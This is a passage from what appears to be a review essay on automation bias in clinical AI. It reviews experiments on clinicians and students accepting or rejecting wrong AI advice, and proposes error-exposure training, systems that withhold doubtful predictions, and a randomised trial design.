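Unlike the clinical studies, these experiments also allow a comparison of responses to earlier and later errors. Vicente and Matute divided the ten wrong recommendations into the first five and the last five. In the first experiment, unwarned participants followed significantly more of the last five, although they should have followed fewer if encountering errors were enough to make people careful. In the second, there was no significant change, and in the third, both the warned and unwarned groups made more errors in the last five.

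Participants generally noticed that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, students given no information estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate. In the second, 82% of the unwarned participants said they had detected errors. So a group can know fairly accurately how often a system fails and still follow it more as the task goes on.

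Part of the explanation may be that the averages combine different kinds of participants. Those who followed the wrong advice most often also rated the AI as more helpful, so they may not have been the ones who noticed its errors. Knowing roughly how often a system fails also doesn't reveal which cases it fails on, and nobody told the participants which ones those were. The students in the spacecraft simulator did find out, which may be why they became more careful. These results cast doubt on the idea that clinicians will become more cautious just by working with a system that sometimes errs.

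### Telling compared with experiencing

Few studies fairly compare telling people about errors with letting them experience errors. The best evidence comes from the engineering students in the spacecraft simulator. The researchers had warned all of them, but those who had also experienced an early failure were less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis, so experience seems to help beyond a warning alone.

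Vicente and Matute's experiments address the opposite question, whether a warning adds anything to experience. All participants who used the AI met the same ten errors, but only some had been warned. The warning helped in two experiments and did little in the third while the AI was on. Because nobody pointed out the errors, participants may not have recognised them. The experiments therefore show what a warning adds to a weaker kind of experience than the simulator provided.

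Vicente and Matute also summarise a study by Vered and colleagues, whose participants they don't describe as clinicians. The participants learned about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and knew that they could contradict it, but they still followed its wrong recommendations. Those who had formed a bad first impression of the AI were more reluctant to accept its advice. This agrees with the simulator results, but a bad impression can also make people less likely to accept good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which promoting a negative attitude towards AI did not consistently stop people from accepting its errors.

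The two approaches cannot fairly be ranked by comparing the larger reduction in the simulator with the reduction of about 8 points from a general warning, because the simulator students had trained for hours on a demanding task, while the online participants spent about 15 minutes comparing two colours. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to a warning, a recognised error, both or neither, and none of these studies did that.

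Even the finding that experience adds to the effect of a warning comes from engineering students, so applying it to clinicians is an inference. That inference is rather weak for written diagnostic advice of the kind Qazi and colleagues tested, because a physician who has seen ChatGPT make one mistake may have little idea what the next one will look like.

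## Evidence from trust measures and routine use: when seeing errors leads to rejecting correct advice

A physician who has seen ChatGPT make one mistake may start rejecting its advice in general, including correct advice. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report whether their exposed students did the same.

### How fewer commission errors can mean worse decisions

An invented example shows how large the problem could be. A clinician sees 100 cases with advice from a system that is right in 90 of them. When she ignores the advice, she is right 70% of the time. At first she follows 95% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. After a training session with planted errors, she follows 80% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice.

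| Correct decisions in 100 cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| She follows correct advice | 85.5 | 72 |
| She ignores correct advice but is right anyway | 3.15 | 12.6 |
| She ignores wrong advice and is right | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Total | 91.45 | 89.5 |

Her commission errors fall by half, from 6 to 3, but she makes about two more wrong decisions overall. She makes 2.1 more correct decisions by rejecting more of the wrong advice, but loses 4.05 by also rejecting more of the correct advice. Because the system is usually right, even a modest drop in her acceptance of correct advice affects many cases. Her total number of correct decisions would not have fallen if she had still followed at least 87% of the correct advice.

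The result also depends on her own skill and on the quality of the system. If she were right 90% of the time without advice, the same change in behaviour would gain her 1.35 correct decisions; she would break even at about 82%. If the system were right in only 70 cases, she would gain about 3 correct decisions even with her original skill. Making people warier is therefore riskiest for novices who use a good system, even though novices are an obvious group to train.

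The example assumes that the clinician is equally likely to be right in every case, but clinicians and software often struggle with the same cases, as the simulated consultations in Madrid showed. If she did too, she would gain less by rejecting wrong advice and lose less by rejecting correct advice. The example also treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital might accept a slightly lower total if it meant fewer missed cancers, even with more needless scans.

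### How errors affect trust and use

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, describes a 1992 study in which Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to examine how faults affect operators' trust. After a temporary fault, trust fell gradually and then gradually recovered. When the fault persisted, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not recover fully when the automation improved, possibly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was working.

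A doctor who turns off a diagnostic program is in the same position as those operators, but one who only disagrees with it still sees its output and may later learn that it was right.

Distrust also had some benefit. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis based on four experiments with the same plant, found that operators monitored automatic controllers more often when they didn't trust them. Their use of the controllers depended on both their trust and their confidence in their own manual control, and operators who distrusted the automation and were sure of themselves were more inclined to take over. If clinicians behave similarly, the same failure could lead a confident consultant, who needs a program's advice less, to reject it and an unsure trainee to keep following it.

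In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err.

The best evidence that people reject a better source of advice comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). It reports five studies with about 2,400 participants, who were mostly young adults at a university laboratory or people recruited online. Participants predicted how well business students had done in their degree, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on human forecasts, which were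 their own in four studies and someone else's in the fifth.

In four of the studies, the researchers randomly decided who would see the model's forecasts and the true results before choosing. In all four, participants who had seen them were less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better choice. On the airline task, its errors were about half as large as people's. In the first study, participants who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 among those who hadn't.

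Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce how often participants chose human forecasts.

Unlike clinicians, participants in these studies had to choose one source for all the forecasts that counted, so they could not accept some of the model's forecasts and reject others. They also had no way to check a forecast before betting on it. In the spacecraft simulator, a student who doubted the aid could open the relevant readings and still accept the diagnosis if the readings supported it. This may be why failures led to more checking in the simulator and to rejection of the model in the forecasting studies. If so, exposure to failures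 is safer where clinicians can check the advice.

People do not always reject computer advice, either. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* notes that some studies find people prefer advice from algorithms, some find they prefer advice from humans, and some find no difference.

### Whether explaining the error helps

The experiments with the camouflaged soldier suggest that knowing why an aid errs affects at least people's trust in it. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more. Lee and See review other results that fit this finding. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant one, and people relied on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault.

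But more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a doctor learns that an ECG program tends to report atrial fibrillation when the tracing is noisy. She can check noisy tracings closely and accept most of the other readings, which would reduce her commission errors with little downside. If she learns only that the program was trained on imperfect data, she may feel reassured without being better able to tell which readings are wrong.

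More of the clinical studies have tested explanations of particular recommendations than explanations of why a system makes mistakes. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful by persuading people to accept it. These results provide little evidence about whether an explanation after a failure would keep clinicians from rejecting correct advice, because the studies explained recommendations instead of past errors.

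### Clinicians who reject correct advice

A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet in which early cancer can develop, shows how harmful under-reliance can be. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the diagnoses of 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, who assessed videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The table shows how their diagnoses changed.

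| Diagnosis without the AI | AI's assessment | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

In 165 of these 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopists gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. In nearly all of those cases, they kept the wrong diagnosis they had made without the AI. They abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 20 decisions. They had fewer wrong AI diagnoses to follow, since the AI was right 85% of the time, but under-reliance still led to far more wrong diagnoses than over-reliance did.

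Greater wariness could easily have done net harm here. If training had prevented all 20 switches to a wrong diagnosis but also led the endoscopists to reject a quarter of the advice behind the 86 corrections, the gain would have disappeared.

Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust in the AI would have made about 16% more of the assessments correct. That overstates the benefit, because blind trust would also have introduced errors in the 55 decisions where the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy would have risen by about 11 percentage points, from 74% to 85%.

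The researchers attribute the rejected advice to "algorithm aversion", but there is no evidence that seeing errors caused it. They describe no feedback on the AI's mistakes. Survey respondents rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy, and most had used little AI in endoscopy before. In interviews, examiners often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, and said that it "did not feel right". Some may have trusted their own eyes more. The display may also have contributed, because 82% of the successful corrections came when the AI's marking stayed on screen continuously for more than three seconds.

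Clinicians can reject a lot of correct advice even before anyone has exposed them to errors. Experts may be especially prone to this. Four of the five studies that compared attitudes in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful than non-experts did. In the Barrett's study, experts kept 72% of their wrong diagnoses when the AI was right, compared with 62% for non-experts. The study had only four experts, so the difference may not be meaningful.

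*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, reports that in other clinical studies trust sometimes fell sharply after people saw a system fail, even though it was performing within the expected range. But clinicians who trust a system less won't necessarily reject correct advice more often. When the spacecraft students' trust fell after an early failure, they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

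### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software exposes clinicians to far more unhelpful advice than any training session does. A doctor may see a warning about an interaction she already knows about, or about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. If most warnings are like this, she may start closing them without reading them, and so dismiss a useful one.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this account. Lee and See report that people tend to respond more slowly to warnings when some are false alarms. Rumours that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, so what people hear about a system can partly offset what they experience.

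Overrides are hard to interpret because many are correct. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts on a ward are useful. One doctor overrides only the 80 useless alerts, while another overrides those and 10 of the useful ones. Their override rates are similar (80% and 90%), but the second doctor has missed half of the useful alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate can also be misleading. It is only 11% for the second doctor, because most of the alerts were useless. The most informative figure is the share of useful alerts that doctors override, but measuring it requires reviewing the accepted alerts too.

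Even that figure would not show that bad alerts caused the dismissals. A doctor on a busy ward sees more useless alerts and has less time to read each one. Lack of time alone might lead her to dismiss just as many useful alerts. Roser and colleagues mention alarm fatigue as a possible source of aversion to AI in endoscopy, but did not test it.

Removing useless alerts for a randomly chosen group of doctors would not fully solve the problem, because those doctors would also be interrupted less often. A simulation could do better by giving every doctor the same number of patients and alerts, varying only how many early alerts were wrong, and then showing all doctors the same useful alerts at the end.

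An alert can also be correct but unhelpful, such as a warning about a drug interaction the doctor already knows. A doctor who dismisses it has learned that the software is tedious, not that it makes mistakes. Overrides are therefore better evidence of how people respond to frequent unhelpful alerts than of how seeing errors affects them.

### Whether ordinary use teaches selective caution

A clinician who has learned selective caution rejects more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians under conditions that seem good for learning it. Each participant judged AI recommendations for 21 short written cases, 11 of which came with wrong advice. After every case, participants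 learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

Participants nevertheless accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones, or 13% excluding cases with no recorded answer. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted the ten later ones 51% of the time, so there is no sign that feedback made them better at rejecting wrong advice. The comparison is rough because the cases came in a fixed order and the later errors may have been more convincing. The study also had no group that received only correct advice.

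Each participant worked through one of two sets of cases. Trust declined over the session in one set but not the other, yet participants accepted wrong advice about equally often in both (49% and 51%). Researchers who measured only trust could have concluded that the participants whose trust declined had become more careful.

These results are much less encouraging than those from the spacecraft simulator, perhaps because the nurses and physicians could check the advice only against a short description of the patient. Each case also described a different patient, so learning that one recommendation was wrong may not have helped them judge the next.

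In ordinary practice, doctors usually get less direct feedback about the software, because they see whether a patient recovers and not whether the software was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could learn from such evidence. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

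The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, but most did not work out that the labels were wrong. They treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was zero for both groups. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others.

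No single recovery could have shown participants that the AI was wrong. They had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, and those who followed the labels made this harder by giving the drug to fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive. The disease was also invented, so some deference to the AI was reasonable. Errors can be even harder to detect in real practice, where outcomes arrive weeks later and depend on much besides the treatment. Even so, 60 decisions in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of work.

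Evidence from working hospitals and clinics is harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues cite deployed systems whose advice clinicians rejected when it conflicted with their first judgement, so patient outcomes did not change. The clinicians may have rejected the advice because of bad experiences with the software, or they may have done so from the first day. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical settings.

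To find out what clinicians learn from months of using a system, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians from the day it is introduced and record how often they accept its correct advice and its wrong advice. They would also need to account for software updates, since clinicians might accept more advice because it had improved. Comparing these clinicians with a group that started using the system later would help separate the effect of experience from other changes at the hospital.

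Such a study would also have to test clinicians without the system, because long-term use might erode their unaided skill. A radiologist who has become worse at reading scans may accept more wrong advice even if she is as wary of the software as ever, and this could easily be mistaken for a change in how she treats advice. In the Barrett's study, taking the AI away lowered the endoscopists' confidence but not their accuracy. However, they were watching the same videos again, so this is weak evidence about the effect of months of use.

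Under-reliance would also do more harm if clinicians had lost skill. If the clinician in the invented example were right only 60% of the time without advice, the same training would lead her to make 3.6 fewer correct decisions per hundred cases, instead of about 2 fewer.

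## What the evidence implies for training clinicians

Training that only makes clinicians more suspicious can lower their overall accuracy, so a good programme would teach them which advice to check and how. Without a randomised trial that exposes clinicians to system failures, most design choices have to rest on experiments with students or on judgement.

| Design choice | Reasonable starting point | Evidence |
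|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error | Both missed problems and wrong recommendations | Tested only in students, one kind at a time |
| Number of errors | At least two of each kind | Untested; one false diagnosis helped students |
| Telling participants about errors | At once for the first errors, at the end for the rest | Timing untested; clinicians have had feedback after every case, but with no comparison group |
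| Correct advice | More than half of the cases | Untested |
| Practice in verifying | State what the source says before deciding | Untested |
| Repetition | After about three months, and after major software updates | Untested |

### Choosing the errors

The evidence best supports including both missed faults and false diagnoses in training. Students in the spacecraft simulator who trained with missed faults became more watchful, but were no better at rejecting false diagnoses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a similar limit in a search task with no automation. They had 160 undergraduates look for a T or an O among similar shapes, and added 50 "probe" displays that always contained a target. After each probe, the students saw where the target was. When every probe contained the same letter, the students found that letter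 more often in the ordinary displays, but not the other letter.

Advice can also be partly wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians often improved weak AI recommendations by adjusting them, although their decisions overall were not significantly better or worse than without AI. A training session on treatment should therefore include some partly wrong advice and score the final plan, because counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss these adjustments.

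The number of errors to include in training may depend on the task. One false diagnosis was enough to change how the simulator students checked, perhaps by teaching them a rule. In the search task, however, the benefit grew as more of the probes contained a given letter. Finding a rare shape depends more on how often people expect it, and Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to that expectation. If the same is true of clinicians, radiologists would need to see more planted errors than prescribers would.

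Trainers should point out the system's errors, because people who don't recognise them may copy them, as the medical students classifying tissue images did. But feedback alone may not be enough. The nurses and physicians Choudhury and colleagues studied learned the right answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

Clinicians also need to know how to check. Being willing to check helps little if they open the right page but misread it, as some of the students seem to have done. Asking clinicians to write down what they read in the source before they decide might prevent some of these errors.

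### A prescribing session from first case to debriefing

A hospital could adapt the materials that Lyell and colleagues used with medical students. A session might have 12 cases, each with a brief patient history, a list of drugs to prescribe, and a drug reference one click away. Short cases should be enough, because the students made about as many errors when prescribing three drugs as when prescribing eight. Before the session, a pharmacist would confirm that each planted error was clear-cut and that every other drug was safe.

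1. Cases 1 and 2 have no alerts. They show how many dangerous drugs the doctors catch with only the reference.
2. In cases 3 to 5, the program works properly. It flags a real danger in two cases and stays silent in the third, where every drug is safe.
3. In case 6, the program warns that paracetamol is dangerous with amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. The reference lists no such interaction. Once the doctor has decided, the trainer reveals that the alert was false.
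4. In case 7, a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis has a urinary infection, and the list includes the antibiotic trimethoprim. Together the two drugs can damage the bone marrow, but the program gives no alert. The trainer again reveals the error after the decision.
5. In cases 8 to 12, the program is right three times, raises one false alert and misses one danger, in random order. The doctors get no feedback until the end.
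6. In the debriefing, the group goes through the last five cases.

Putting false alerts and missed dangers in separate training cases makes it easier for doctors to see that the two call for different checks. A doctor who gets a false alert knows which drug to look up, but when the program gives no alert, she has to decide for herself which drugs to check. Looking up every drug would take too long on a real ward, so trainers could teach doctors a short list to always check, such as methotrexate, insulin and anticoagulants.

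The debriefing should cover how often the doctors followed false alerts, missed dangers, overrode correct alerts, and made the correct decision overall. Each doctor's last five cases include only one false alert and one missed danger, so these figures should be used to assess the group, not individual doctors. If the group overrides many correct alerts, the session may have made the doctors too suspicious.

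The trainer should also explain why the program failed, if the hospital knows. Suppose the program missed the methotrexate because an outside clinic had prescribed it and the program reads only the hospital's records. The doctors would then know to check for outside prescriptions. Finally, the trainer should tell them how often the real program is wrong, because four errors in ten cases is probably far more than they will see at work.

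Radiologists have no equivalent of the drug reference, so they would need other ways to check the AI's output. *When AI Gets it Wrong* (Hodder, 2025) gives the example of an AI that mistakes scarring from an operation for an infection on a chest X-ray. Radiologists can catch this kind of mistake by checking the patient's history and earlier scans. For missed findings, trainers could use old scans on which the AI overlooked a cancer that doctors later confirmed.

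### Current proposals and their evidence

Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, proposes that hospitals collect AI misreadings for teaching. In one suggested exercise, residents would review scans that the hospital's AI has flagged for bleeding and explain whether they agree. This would expose them to false alarms but not to missed bleeds, so the exercise also needs scans of bleeds that the AI failed to flag.

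AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues, who tested heatmaps with six breast radiologists, call for training on common AI failures and teaching based on disagreements between radiologist and AI. The researchers also suggest that radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's, which would make such disagreements easy for hospitals to find. But when the radiologist and the AI miss the same cancer, they don't disagree, so hospitals would have to identify those cases from later diagnoses.

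The proposal closest to the simulator experiments concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommend simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. They also recommend that clinicians assess the patient independently first, look for contradictions, and pause when the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

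None of these three proposals has outcome data. The chatbot exercise by Hayden and colleagues has some, but none on whether students were more careful afterwards. Such evidence is often missing in this field. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews, found that they generally recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether they work. Four of the reviews recommend some form of education.

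Hospitals in the European Union will have to prepare staff anyway. *Beyond Automation* reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airport security officers rarely see a real gun or bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. An officer who spots an inserted weapon learns immediately that it was artificial.

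For an officer screening baggage, finding a planted weapon is more like finding a planted tumour than resisting wrong advice. A planted tumour that the AI left unmarked would give radiologists practice at avoiding omission errors. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 undergraduates, Becker and colleagues found that probes raised the share of rare targets detected from 68% to 76%. The students looked sooner at shapes resembling the most common probe, but they didn't look at more of the display. Planted tumours would therefore probably need to resemble the ones the AI misses. Realism is difficult even for baggage, where Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected images sometimes look wrong.

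Planting wrong advice in the care of real patients is much harder to justify. A fake gun delays a passenger briefly, but a fake drug alert could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment, and suppressing a real alert could kill a patient. Even if the software corrected itself within a minute, a colleague might already have acted on the advice. Staff who know that some alerts are fake may also dismiss a real one as a test.

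Adding old scans with known diagnoses to a radiologist's worklist would be safer if the software identified them as soon as she finished and kept them out of current patients' records. Reading the old scans would still take time away from current patients. If managers used the results to single out weak performers, as airports do, radiologists might protect themselves by reporting more doubtful findings and recalling more healthy people.

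### Practice for errors that are becoming rare

As systems become more accurate, clinicians meet fewer errors. Suppose a doctor receives 20 recommendations a day. If the system is right 90% of the time, she gets about two wrong ones a day. At 99% she gets one a week, and at 99.9% one every ten weeks. At that last rate, the four planted errors in the prescribing session are nearly as many as she would meet in a year. She also won't notice every error she meets. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists and airport officers, like students, miss more targets when targets are rare.

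But routine checking also becomes less worthwhile as accuracy rises. If each check takes 30 seconds and catches any error present, the doctor spends five minutes on checks for every error she finds at 90% accuracy, and more than eight hours at 99.9%. Few hospitals could spare the time to check every recommendation. Training for a very accurate system should concentrate on situations where it is known to fail and on decisions where an error would do the most harm.

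It is not known how long the effect of exposure lasts in clinicians, so any schedule for repeating the training is a guess. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport officers need recurrent computer-based training to keep their detection rates high, and that international rules require it. That training builds skill in reading X-ray images, so the need to repeat it is weak evidence of how long caution towards software lasts. A hospital could retest one group after three months and set the retraining interval by how much their performance had dropped.

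### Changing the system instead

Another option is for the AI to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In a simulation based on 40 clinicians' readings of 200 knee scans, this cut automation bias by an estimated 42%. But the simulation assumed that when the AI withheld advice, clinicians would decide as they would without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to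 the clinician. The table covers decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, and the same kinds of decision made without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated when they didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated when they needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

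Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction carried no information about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work and by only 2 points among those who had. The difference could reflect what the experienced users had learned from the software, but they were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance.

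The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, but a real system would have to guess. In the simulations reported in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding predictions helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but showing all of them worked better when the AI was more accurate.

Asking for a judgement before showing the advice seems to improve final decisions less than one might hope. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which 150 and 260 members of the public assessed the guilt of fictional defendants. In the first, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen it too, only 43% gave a correct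 final answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group who were correct with the AI's assessment in front of them. Most of those who got it wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt rather than adopting the AI's view. The second experiment also found no lasting advantage from judging first.

These participants weren't clinicians, but the radiologists tested by Pesapane and colleagues also gained little from reading the image first. A first judgement could still help in training, because the debriefing can then show each clinician which correct answers they abandoned.

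The evidence on explanations is mixed. Heatmaps roughly halved the radiologists' errors, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians' performance did not recover even when explanations showed them that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

Unlike training, a change to the system applies to every case without staff having to remember anything. But withholding advice, like the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested, works only when the software can detect that its advice is doubtful. Clinicians would still need training for cases where the software rates wrong advice as reliable.

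### The missing trial

A trial could randomly assign clinicians to four groups to test the effect of seeing an automated system fail. All would hear the same warning and practise on the same number of cases. The first group would see only correct advice. The second would also see cases where the system missed a problem, the third would also see wrong recommendations, and the fourth would see both kinds of failure. Afterwards, every clinician would be tested on twelve cases in random order, ten with correct advice, one with a new missed problem and one with a new wrong recommendation. They would repeat the test with fresh cases about three months later.

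Suppose 20% of clinicians who had only heard the warning followed the wrong recommendation, compared with 5% of those who had practised with such errors. These are the rates that Reichenbach and colleagues found in engineering students. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the two-sided 5% level, with one test per person, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 72.4

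This rounds up to 73 people per group, or 292 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An exact test would need nearly 90 per group. If one in five clinicians failed to return after three months, the trial would need to enroll 92 per group, or 368 in all. If training lowered the rate only to 10%, each group would need 197 people, even without dropouts.

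Giving each person several wrong recommendations would reduce these sample sizes, but the first might teach people to catch later ones. In the spacecraft simulator, students with no earlier exposure largely caught up after one missed fault. Researchers can repeat correct advice with less risk of such learning. Detecting a rise in rejected correct advice from 5% to 10% would take 432 people per group with one correct recommendation each, but about 80 with ten each if each person's responses were weakly correlated (0.1).

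Recruiting several hundred clinicians is feasible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 for a survey that took about 20 minutes and paid each participant $50. This trial would take each clinician an hour or more, plus a second test months later, so it would probably need several hospitals to set aside working time for it.
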